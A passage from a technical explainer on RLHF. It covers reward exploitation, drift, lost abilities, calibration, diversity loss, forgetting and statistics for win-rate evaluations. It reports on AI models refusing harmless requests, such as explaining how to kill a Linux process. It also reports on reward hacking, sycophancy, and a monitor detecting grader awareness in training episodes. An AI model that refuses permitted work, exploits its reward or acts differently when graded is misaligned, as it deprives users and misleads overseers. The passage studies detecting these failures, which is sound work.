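| Win rate against reference responses | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| GRPO variant, no restraint | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| With a KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| With gradient regularisation instead | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

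Gradient regularisation beat a KL penalty by less than 2 points for the two smaller models and by 6.4 points for the largest. The 1.5B maths policy that had collapsed to 1.9% accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In a larger maths run, gradient regularisation increased the time for each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

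Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could make things worse if a wrong answer sits on a broad, flat peak in the reward, though they didn't see this happen. A reward that rises gently with every extra sentence might be such a case, and their experiments don't show whether the method would keep a model from exploiting it.

**Advantage sign robustness** looks at each response separately. An error that flips the sign of a response's advantage pushes the policy the wrong way. Ono and colleagues calculate how much the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip the sign:

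$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

Here $A_j$ is the response's advantage, $h_j$ is the reward model's internal vector for it, and $\bar h$ is the average vector for its group. The method multiplies each advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j$.

Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but the first response's vector is 2 units from the group's average and the second's is 10. Their values of Δ are 0.25 and 0.05. If ε is 0.1, the first response keeps 60% of its advantage, while the second has its advantage multiplied by −1, so training makes it less likely. An unusual response therefore needs a much larger advantage before training reinforces it.

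This method gave the best result in three of the four columns above and took no more time per step than ordinary training. On the Qwen summaries it was about level with the single reward model, while another method, which changes how the reward model is trained, reached 78.3. The researchers chose the settings for every method using gold win rates, which in practice would take many human judgements. The method also doesn't replace the KL penalty, since the gold score collapsed at a β of 0.001 whether or not the method was used.

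In all these tests, the labels came from the same gold model that defined the truth, so the results don't cover sycophancy or persuasive errors that come from human judgements. Fixing those problems requires better judgements rather than more comparisons from the same hurried people. Developers could give annotators more time per comparison, use annotators who can check the facts, or add a separate reward for accuracy.

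### Detecting exploitation during a run

Exploitation shows up as a gap between the measured reward and an independent measure of quality, which developers can get in several ways.

The easiest way to detect a model exploiting its reward is to score it with a second reward model. In 2022, Anthropic split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the two for reinforcement learning. After about 150,000 training samples, as Lambert describes, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This check reveals errors specific to one reward model, but not mistakes common to all the annotators, because both halves of the data contain them.

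A developer can also measure the reward model's accuracy on pairs of the policy's current responses. In Ono and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell towards 50% as the policy drifted under ordinary training, but stayed around 60% with their method. With 200 newly labelled pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, just enough to distinguish 60% from guessing. At five minutes a pair and $30 an hour, labelling would cost $500 in wages for each saved version of the model.

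The size of the policy gradient is available during training without extra computation. In Ackermann and colleagues' unconstrained maths runs, it began to rise when the exploitation started. It may stay small if the policy is exploiting a flat peak in the reward, so a steady gradient doesn't rule out exploitation.

Small edits can test for particular exploits. A developer can take a few hundred responses, add a paragraph to each that repeats its content, and see whether the reward goes up. Adding headings without changing the words tests whether formatting alone raises the reward. To test for sycophancy, the developer can ask the policy factual questions twice each, with the user stating opposite opinions, and count how often the answer changes to match the user's opinion. These tests are best run on the reward model before training and on the policy during training.

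Reading the model's reasoning may reveal explicit attempts to satisfy a grader, but it will miss some. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor that measures a model's internal activations. It detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including some where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

If any of these checks fails, the safest option is to go back to the last saved version that passed. The developer can then have people compare responses that contain the exploit with responses that don't, and retrain the reward model on the results before continuing. If people prefer the responses with the exploit, the developer needs to change the annotation guidelines first.

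## Drift from the starting model

Preference training is supposed to change the model, so distance from the reference model isn't a fault in itself. If training replaces a model's invented citations with statements that it has no source, the model has moved a long way on those prompts, and users are better off. Drift becomes a problem when the model loses something the training wasn't meant to remove, such as skill at translation or variety in its story ideas.

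A model can lose abilities even when its reward has almost no errors to exploit. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that handles images and text, on five visual reasoning tasks in turn. They rewarded correct answers and penalized responses under 20 words. After GRPO on all five tasks, the model's average over 11 other benchmark scores had fallen from 59.5 to 53.1. Its score on DocVQA, which tests reading of scanned documents, fell from 65.0 to 54.8.

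A model can also exploit a bad reward with very little drift. Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's false claim in half of its responses, and the reward model scores agreement higher. A policy that always agrees, but otherwise writes what the reference model would, has a KL divergence from the reference model of only $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

### What a KL figure leaves out

That calculation works for any policy that keeps a share $p$ of the reference model's responses, in their original proportions, and drops the rest. Its divergence is $-\ln p$, which is 0.11 nats if it drops a tenth of the responses and 0.69 nats if it drops half. The usual KL divergence averages over the responses that the policy produces, so dropped responses have little effect on it.

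The KL divergence from the starting model is an average over prompts. If a policy has moved 1 nat on each of 999 prompts and 50 nats on one prompt in Danish, the average is 1.05 nats. Developers usually measure KL on the training prompts, which may include no Danish.

Luo and colleagues prove what a developer would have to measure to be sure that an old ability is safe. Let $K_{\text{old}}$ be the divergence on the *old* task's prompts, averaged over the old policy's responses. For a task scored right or wrong, the change in accuracy is at most

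$$\sqrt{K_{\text{old}}/2}.$$

If the finetuned model's KL divergence from the starting model is 0.02 nats per response on a task's prompts, its success rate on that task can fall by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. A low KL on the finetuning prompts limits the loss on an old task only if those prompts are similar to the old task's prompts.

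KL also compares tokens rather than meanings. Jiang and colleagues point out that "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" are far apart as token sequences although they mean nearly the same, while "Hi there" and "Hit there" are close. Their method also penalizes changes in the model's internal representations, to catch differences that token probabilities don't show.

Some papers report KL per response and others report it per token. If responses average 500 tokens, 10 nats per response is the same as 0.02 nats per token.

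### Lost abilities

The best-known case is now history. After PPO, OpenAI's InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (common sense) and French-to-English translation. OpenAI's remedy was to mix pretraining into the reinforcement learning. Each update raised the reward on customers' prompts and also raised the log-probability of ordinary pretraining text:

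$$J(\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\big[\log\pi(\text{text})\big],$$

where $J$ is the usual KL-penalised objective and γ sets the weight of the extra term. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), this substantially reduced the lost performance, which researchers call the alignment tax. It didn't remove all of it. OpenAI also tried raising β instead, which lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores.

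The main cause here was probably the prompt mix. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted text written for them, so few of the training prompts required the kind of reading comprehension these tests measure. The reward therefore couldn't favour keeping that skill, and the KL penalty applied only to the prompts in the mix. Amazon's results with Rufus-Air support this explanation, since filtering the prompts was enough to prevent most of the damage to other abilities.

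### Overconfidence

A language model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Pretrained models are often well calibrated, but RLHF can make their calibration worse. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites OpenAI's finding that this happened to GPT-4 on question answering. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that models trained with RLHF or DPO tend to be confident whether or not they are accurate.

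The objective alone can make a model overconfident, even with sensible labels. Suppose each question in a set has two plausible answers. The reference model gives one of them a probability of 0.7, and that answer is correct 70% of the time. Annotators with no better information also prefer it 70% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores it $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, higher than the other answer. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of that answer by about 4,800. This raises its probability to 99.99%, but it is still correct only 70% of the time.

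Most chatbot users never see these probabilities, but software that passes uncertain questions to a person may depend on them. If the overconfidence is similar across questions, dividing the model's raw scores by a constant (11 in the example) corrects much of it. A developer needs questions with known answers to find the constant, and has to find it again after each training run.

### Less varied responses

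The same arithmetic makes responses less varied when people have different tastes. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one of two endings to a story, and the reference model writes each ending equally often. The best policy writes the more popular ending 60% of the time at β = 1, but 98% of the time at β = 0.1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proves that RLHF over-represents majorities in this way, and notes that the same happens with choices that hardly matter, such as which of two synonyms to use.

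A large β introduces a different bias, towards responses the reference model already writes often. If 60% of people prefer the popular ending but the reference model writes it only 10% of the time, the best policy at β = 1 writes it 14% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the KL penalty itself causes this bias, and that replacing KL with related measures of divergence doesn't remove it.

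In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured how much variety a 7B LLaMA model lost at each stage of training to summarise Reddit posts. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After PPO, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after SFT, and summaries of different posts were somewhat more alike. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model didn't make summaries of different posts more alike in wording or meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain that effect. A test of whether the summaries contradicted one another found no clear change.

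The PPO model lost variety but did better than the SFT model on new kinds of input. With general instructions, however, early tests showed no meaningful difference in variety. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, which were designed for short texts, don't work well on long responses.

Newer evidence points more to SFT as a cause of the loss of output diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) tested saved versions of Olmo 3 7B from every stage on 15 tasks. The table gives the average change in semantic variety (how much 16 responses to one prompt differ in meaning) as a share of the pretrained model's variety.

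| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

SFT trained the Think version on reasoning from only two other models, while Instruct's SFT data came from more sources. DPO then removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left after SFT. Versions trained by reinforcement learning alone, without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of their variety. However, their rewards were mostly for checkable results, so this doesn't show that RLHF alone would preserve as much.

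Some of the lost variety was in incorrect responses. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 38% of the drop in variety remained on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and 83% remained on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions. In creative writing, an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, but 16 samples from the finished models contained the equivalent of about 2.6 different stories, compared with 6.9 for the pretrained model. The finished models are therefore better for someone who wants one good story, but not for a teacher who wants thirty different ones.

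*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's output can be more varied than the human text it should match, depending on the model and the dataset, so loss of variety isn't inevitable.

### Annotators' preference for typical text

The labels may also contribute. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people prefer familiar, predictable text, and that training amplifies this preference. They assume that the learned reward is

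$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x),$$

where α measures how strongly annotators favour text that the pretrained model finds likely, and ε depends only on the prompt. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. Any exponent above 1 makes likely responses even more likely.

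In 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of human ratings, annotators tended to rate the more typical response as more helpful even though both responses had the same correctness rating. The estimated strength of this tendency, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 when typicality was measured with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base.

Suppose three jokes are equally good and the reference model writes them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The estimate α = 0.57 uses log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so α has to be divided by the response's length. For 20-token jokes and β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.3, and the most typical joke's probability rises to 55%. Using 0.57 directly would overstate the effect, giving an exponent of 6.7 and a probability of 97%. Equally correct responses can also differ in quality, since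 typical text may be clearer. The ratings do seem biased towards typical text, but these numbers don't establish how much of the lost variety that bias causes.

Zhang and colleagues also found a remedy that needs no training. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as the ordinary prompt and recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how the model is used can't solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was switching off the model's reasoning, which recovered almost no variety. At least some of the variety seems to remain in the tuned model, though users need the right prompt to get it.

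### Needless refusals

In 2023, the chat version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, saying that harming living beings is wrong. Claude 2.1 refused a similar question about Python processes. People said such models had had "too much RLHF".

Lambert considers it inaccurate to blame the training method for refusals of harmless requests. The developers' data collection guidelines set the balance between safety and helpfulness, so the causes were mainly the labels and the prompt mix, though system prompts also affected the behaviour. If nearly every training prompt containing "kill" is a dangerous request and the chosen response is a refusal, the word alone predicts that refusing will be rewarded. The remedy is to add harmless prompts that look dangerous and pair them with helpful chosen responses.

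Refusals like these have become less common as developers have narrowed the set of topics they treat as harmful and built tests for over-refusal. Developers still have to test both harmless and harmful prompts after every run, because a model that refuses fewer harmless requests may also refuse fewer harmful ones. DPO can also directly reduce refusals of harmful requests through likelihood displacement.

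### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much SFT and reinforcement learning make a model forget. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. The reinforcement learning was GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. Since each training setting gives a different trade-off between learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs. As the new skill improved, scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics.

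In one study, forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from the starting model on the new task's prompts, measured by KL averaged over the starting model's responses. A curve based on this measure alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. It explained 96% in a small image-recognition experiment, where it predicted forgetting better than changes in the network's weights or internal activations did.

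Reinforcement learning moves the model less far from its starting point than supervised finetuning (SFT) does, because it reweights responses that the model already writes. Suppose a model writes responses A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and both B and C are correct. Keeping only the correct responses raises B to 0.6 and C to 0.4. The KL divergence from the starting model is then 0.69 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. SFT on responses from a teacher that always writes C also gives perfect accuracy, but the divergence is 1.61 nats.

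Two further experiments support this explanation. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise KL forgot even less than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry task, the researchers tested whether learning from bad responses reduced forgetting. Training only on the model's own correct responses worked about as well as GRPO, while SimPO on correct and incorrect responses from outside sources forgot about as much as SFT. This suggests that offline preference training loses the advantage of forgetting less. But this was only one task, and SimPO has no reference model, so DPO, which has one, might do better.

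Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they also attribute it to training on the model's own responses. SFT on responses written by the starting model wasn't enough, but having the model write new responses at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting a lot, and did so more efficiently than full reinforcement learning. *GFT* (2026) similarly reports that SFT produced the largest KL and the most forgetting in a 1.5B mathematics model.

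Work from 2026 has also raised objections. Luo and colleagues argue that earlier tests were too easy, because the model may have seen similar data in pretraining. On their five newer tasks, reinforcement learning forgot a good deal:

| Training of Qwen3-VL-4B | Average accuracy just after each task | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 |
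| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| Continual policy optimisation (their method) | 69.7 | 67.3 |

These results contradict the idea that reinforcement learning is immune to forgetting, but they are consistent with the finding that it causes less forgetting than SFT, since SFT still lost about twice as much as GRPO.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, question the role of KL. They used the same 3B model and a similar science task. Their reinforcement learning model retained more of its old abilities than the SFT model despite having a *larger* KL divergence. It also kept using about 68% of the attention heads (small parts of the network that pass information between tokens) that the original model relied on for the task, compared with 52% after SFT. But they started reinforcement learning from the SFT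 model, so reinforcement learning may have repaired some of the damage from SFT instead of avoiding it.

How much a model forgets during SFT also depends on the teacher that wrote the training responses. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on responses from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose own responses were presumably closer to the teacher's. On one difficult science test, the Qwen model trained by SFT outscored the ones trained by reinforcement learning.

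All these experiments used rewards based on checkable answers. A reward model learned from preferences adds errors that training can exploit, so RLHF may move the policy further from the starting model than these results suggest.

### Controls and their costs

Developers usually choose β with a sweep, in which they train with several values, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, and compare the results on the same tests. Each value requires a full run, though short runs on part of the data can rule out the extremes. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that, in theory, a lower β gives less variety. But when Kirk and colleagues raised β, both performance and the variety of summaries for each post fell. Developers therefore have to measure variety at each setting instead of assuming that a higher β preserves it.

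Stopping early needs no extra training, but the developer has to save versions often and test each one, and gives up any later improvement.

*Changing the reference model.* Some developers replace the reference model with a recent version of the policy, which lets training continue after the penalty has brought it to a halt. The cost is that the penalty no longer limits the total distance. If a run reaches the best policy for β and then restarts with that policy as the reference, the next optimum is

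$$\pi_2\;\propto\;\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta},$$

which is the same as a single run at half the β. Four rounds at β = 1 end where one round at β = 0.25 would. Developers who do this should keep the original model and continue to measure drift from it.

*Mixing in other data.* Pretraining text, SFT examples or prompts from earlier tasks can protect old abilities. Mixing them in takes computing time and may slow the preference gains, and the developer has to know which abilities to protect. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model that blends old and new behaviour. In this model, SFT on new data alone eventually removes all the old behaviour, while including a share λ of old data preserves a share λ of it. For reinforcement learning with a target that already includes the old behaviour, mixing doesn't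 change the ideal result, but it helps when small batches would otherwise contain too few old examples.

Luo and colleagues' method is for developers who no longer have the old data. After each task, it marks the parameters that changed most and penalises further changes to them. Its final accuracy was 67.3, compared with 56.2 when the same number of randomly chosen parameters were protected, so the choice of parameters matters. The tests covered three sizes of one model family and did not include preference rewards.

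*Averaging weights.* A developer can combine the parameters of the starting model and the tuned one:

$$\theta_w=(1-w)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+w\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}.$$

Averaging the parameters of the starting and finetuned models, with weight $w$ on the finetuned model, gives a range of models from one training run, from $w=0$ (no change) to $w=1$ (the full change). This takes almost no compute, but a network's behaviour doesn't vary in proportion to its parameters, so each mixture needs testing. Averaging may also undo some of the wanted change along with the unwanted. None of the experiments described here tested this method.

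### Does a KL penalty do more than stop training sooner?

Most of the evidence, including Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment, suggests that the KL penalty does little more than limit how far the model drifts from the starting model. Lambert disagrees, arguing that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation even at the same KL divergence, though training may need more steps.

The results for lost abilities are similar. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO at β = 0.05 and β = 0 and found nearly the same trade-off between learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. In Luo and colleagues' table, the penalty raised the 4B model's final accuracy by 3.7 points, but it gave no consistent gain across the three model sizes and always slowed learning.

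Penalizing drift from the starting model is still useful in practice because the drift then tends to level off, whereas without a penalty it can continue until someone stops the run. The penalty is a poor way to protect abilities that the training prompts don't exercise. For InstructGPT, mixing in data that exercises those abilities worked better.

### Choosing among three checkpoints

Suppose a developer saved three versions of a model during a finetuning run. The numbers in this example are made up. Win rates come from 400 comparisons with the starting model, and benchmark changes are in percentage points.

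| Checkpoint | Win rate | KL (nats per response) | Average change, 10 benchmarks | Worst single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 58% | 4 | −0.2 | −0.8 (coding) |
| Middle | 66% | 11 | −0.7 | −2.4 (translation) |
| Late | 69% | 30 | −0.5 | −7.0 (translation) |

The choice depends on the limit:

- *The average may fall by at most 1 point.* All three pass, and the late version wins.
- *No benchmark may fall by more than 3 points.* The late version fails, so the developer releases the middle one.
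- *No benchmark may fall by more than 1 point.* Only the early version passes.

The late version has a better average than the middle one because gains elsewhere outweigh its loss in translation. Its lead in win rate is also within the margin of error, about 6.5 points for the difference between two such rates. A developer whose users never translate anything might reasonably accept the loss, but should decide that before seeing the table, because afterwards it is too easy to dismiss whichever ability the highest-scoring version lost as unimportant.

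Limits on how far a benchmark score may fall also have to account for the benchmark's margin of error. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and between two versions of a model 5% of the answers change from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. The measured score falls by 1 point, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. A 1-point limit on that benchmark would reject good versions by chance, so the developer needs either more questions or a looser limit.

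KL was not the deciding factor in any of these cases. An increase from 11 to 30 nats with only a three-point gain in win rate is a good reason to test the late version further, particularly on prompts unlike those in training. But a fixed limit of, say, 10 nats would have ruled out the middle version without any evidence that its extra distance from the starting model did harm.

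## Testing whether people prefer the tuned model

A developer can't tell from a training run's reward or loss whether people will prefer the new model. The reward can keep rising while the policy collapses, as in one of the *R-Align* runs, and the DPO loss is computed only on the stored pairs, not on the new responses users will see. To find out which model people prefer, someone has to show them responses from both.

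### A blind test

The test usually compares the tuned model with the one it started from, or with the one people use now. A sound version works like this:

1. *Collect new prompts.* They should resemble real requests and appear nowhere in the training data. Exact matching misses lightly edited copies. Chang and colleagues therefore took about 20 eight-word phrases from each benchmark question and dropped any SFT example that contained at least half of them. With some further checks, they removed 4,187 examples from a mix of about 9 million.
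2. *Generate one response from each model.* Use the same system prompt and length limit for both, and keep whatever comes out. Picking the better of two samples for one model would turn the test into best-of-2.
3. *Hide the models' names and randomise the order.* People have position biases too. In May 2026 the operators of Arena, a public voting site, corrected for one that favoured the response on the left.
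4. *Offer a tie.* Otherwise annotators have to guess when two responses are equally good, and may pick the one that looks neater.
5. *Use annotators who supplied none of the training labels.* The policy has already learned the tastes of those who did.
6. *Ask which response is more correct, which is better written, and which is better overall.*
7. *Fix the number of comparisons in advance.* Someone who checks the result after every 50 comparisons, and stops once it looks significant, will declare too many winners.

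Asking about style and correctness separately can reveal a loss that the overall choice hides. If the tuned model wins 58% of comparisons overall, 66% on style and 46% on correctness, a developer who asked only the overall question would see a success, although the model may have become less accurate. Annotators also need enough time and access to sources to judge correctness, since people who had only a few minutes often accepted persuasive wrong answers.

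### What 220 wins out of 400 means

Suppose the tuned model wins 220 of 400 comparisons, with no ties. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the prompts in a test as a random sample from all the prompts that could have been in it. The win rate is 55%, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45}{400}}\approx 0.025.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives about 50.1% to 59.9%. The result only just favours the tuned model, because with one win fewer the interval would include 50%.

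**Ties.** Now suppose the result is 180 wins, 140 losses and 80 ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is still 55%, but the scores vary less because some of them are 0.5. The standard error becomes $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)/n}$, where $s$ is the score for each comparison, and the interval narrows to 50.6–59.4%. Miller notes that the report on Llama 3 used the win-or-lose formula even for fractional scores, which made those intervals too wide. Dropping the ties instead gives 180 wins out of 320, or 56.3%, with an interval of 50.8–61.7%. Both methods are legitimate, but the second measures the win rate only among comparisons with a winner, so a developer should publish all three counts.

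**Repeated prompts.** If four annotators each judge the same 100 pairs, the developer has 400 judgements but only 100 prompts. A prompt that happens to suit the tuned model may produce four wins at once. Miller's remedy is to add the products of the deviations within each prompt:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}.$$

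Here $c$ stands for a prompt, $i$ and $j$ for two judgements on it, and $\bar s$ for the overall win rate. If the four annotators always agree, the 400 judgements give as much information as 100 independent ones, and the interval for a 55% win rate runs from about 45% to 65%. If their judgements have a correlation of 0.5, the interval runs from about 47% to 63%. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction roughly tripled the standard error.

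Extra judgements on the same prompts still help a little. Suppose the tuned model's chance of winning is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. Miller's formula shows that a second independent judgement on every prompt cuts the variance of the win rate by a third, while doubling the number of prompts cuts it by half.

Smaller differences take more comparisons to detect. If the true win rate is 55%, a test with 400 comparisons has only about an even chance of producing a confidence interval that excludes 50%. The table shows roughly how many comparisons raise that chance to 80%, assuming each uses a different prompt and there are no ties. The wages are for five minutes per comparison at $30 an hour.

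| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | $475 |
| 55% | 780 | $1,950 |
| 53% | 2,200 | $5,500 |
| 52% | 4,900 | $12,250 |
| 51% | 19,600 | $49,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many comparisons. Few developers will pay $49,000 to detect a 51% win rate, an improvement that few users would notice.

Testing many versions makes a false positive more likely. If a developer runs separate tests on ten versions that are all exactly as good as the starting model, there is a 22% chance that at least one will have a win-rate interval entirely above 50%. The Python library *evalci* (2026) applies standard corrections for this, and also calculates sample sizes and clustered standard errors. A simpler precaution is to choose the best version with one set of prompts and measure its win rate with another.

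### People and AI judges on the same responses

AI judges make thousands of comparisons affordable, but the developer needs to know whether these judges reach the same result as people. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, from May 2026, includes a small test of this. It compared a 7B model before and after reinforcement learning, using 50 prompts from each of three writing and chat benchmarks. Three people and four AI judges assessed the same 150 pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote which.

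| Judge | Tuned model wins | Ties | Tuned model loses | Wins, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 45.3–54.7% | 34.0–46.7% | 8.0–11.3% | 83–85% |
| Majority of people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% | 85% |
| Individual AI judges | 56.7–62.0% | 23.3–26.7% | 14.7–16.7% | 77–81% |
| Majority of AI judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% | 83% |

The AI judges gave the tuned model many more wins than people did, but also more losses. Among the pairs where the majority picked a winner, people chose the tuned model slightly more often than the AI judges did. The main difference was that people had more ties, though a tie didn't mean quite the same thing for both groups. People could choose a tie directly. Each AI judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if it picked a different winner each time.

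The tuned model won 76 pairs and lost 13 by majority vote of the human annotators, which is good evidence that it was better on these prompts. The test is weak evidence about AI judges in general, because the annotators were unpaid non-experts recruited internally, and the paper describes the test as a diagnostic check without the statistical power of a proper human evaluation. Matching totals also don't establish that people and AI judges preferred the same responses, because two judges can disagree on many pairs and still produce the same win rate.

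Agreement on individual pairs is therefore worth measuring separately. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports Cohen's kappa values of 0.62 to 0.71 between people and five AI judges, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If there were two equally common outcomes, the judges would agree with people on about 81–86% of pairs.

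AI judges may consistently favor formatting more than people do. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people chose the version of a response with Markdown formatting 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73–97% of the time. Only two people took part, on 30 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But if preference training has added headings and bullet points to a model's responses, an AI judge could easily overstate the improvement.

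An AI judge can also give different verdicts on the same item. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that the least stable judge does this about 40 times as often as the most stable. Averaging over many pairs reduces this noise, but it can't remove the effect of using one particular judge and one wording of its instructions. Suppose changing either would typically move the win rate by 3 points. With 10,000 comparisons, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 1 point, so the interval will often exclude the result that most other judges would have given.

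*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured this kind of error in tasks about safety and political ideology. The usual standard errors were 53–70% too small, so the corrected ones were about two to three times as large. In data from Chatbot Arena, the usual 95% intervals contained the right value less often as the sample grew. A developer can roughly gauge the problem by repeating a test with two or three judges and several wordings, then comparing the results with a few hundred human judgements.

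### Length-controlled win rates

Many of the experiments described earlier used AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Its original win rate was easy to manipulate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report that a version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% when asked to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when asked to give as much detail as possible.

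A length-controlled win rate is an estimate of how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big(\theta+\phi\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s}+\psi\gamma_x\Big).$$

Here θ is the model's advantage over the baseline, Δ is the difference in length, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The corrected win rate is the average prediction over all the instructions with the length term set to zero.

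Suppose θ is 0.2, φ is 0.8 and a response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we leave out the last term, the predicted chance of winning is 69%. If we also leave out the length term, it is 55%, so most of the apparent advantage came from length.

The correction narrowed the range for GPT-4 to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for that improvement was borderline (p = 0.07). The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open ones trained with RLHF, which suggests that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer responses.

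Developers can try to game the corrected score too. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's responses to a few characters and left intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ lowered it to 12.2%, which is still too high for a model that mostly produced fragments.

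Length control can also remove a real improvement. If a warning about drug interactions makes a response both longer and better, the regression may attribute the win to length. The correction also leaves each verdict unchanged, as *Pinned and Still Unstable* points out, so it can't fix a judge's mistakes on particular prompts.

Length control doesn't always favour models trained to be brief. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) presents a training method that limits length. On the hard prompts in Arena-Hard v2, the resulting model's score fell from 20.40 to 17.30 after length control, only slightly above the 16.60 of a model trained without that method. Developers should report win rates with and without length control, along with the average length of each model's responses.

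### What public votes measure

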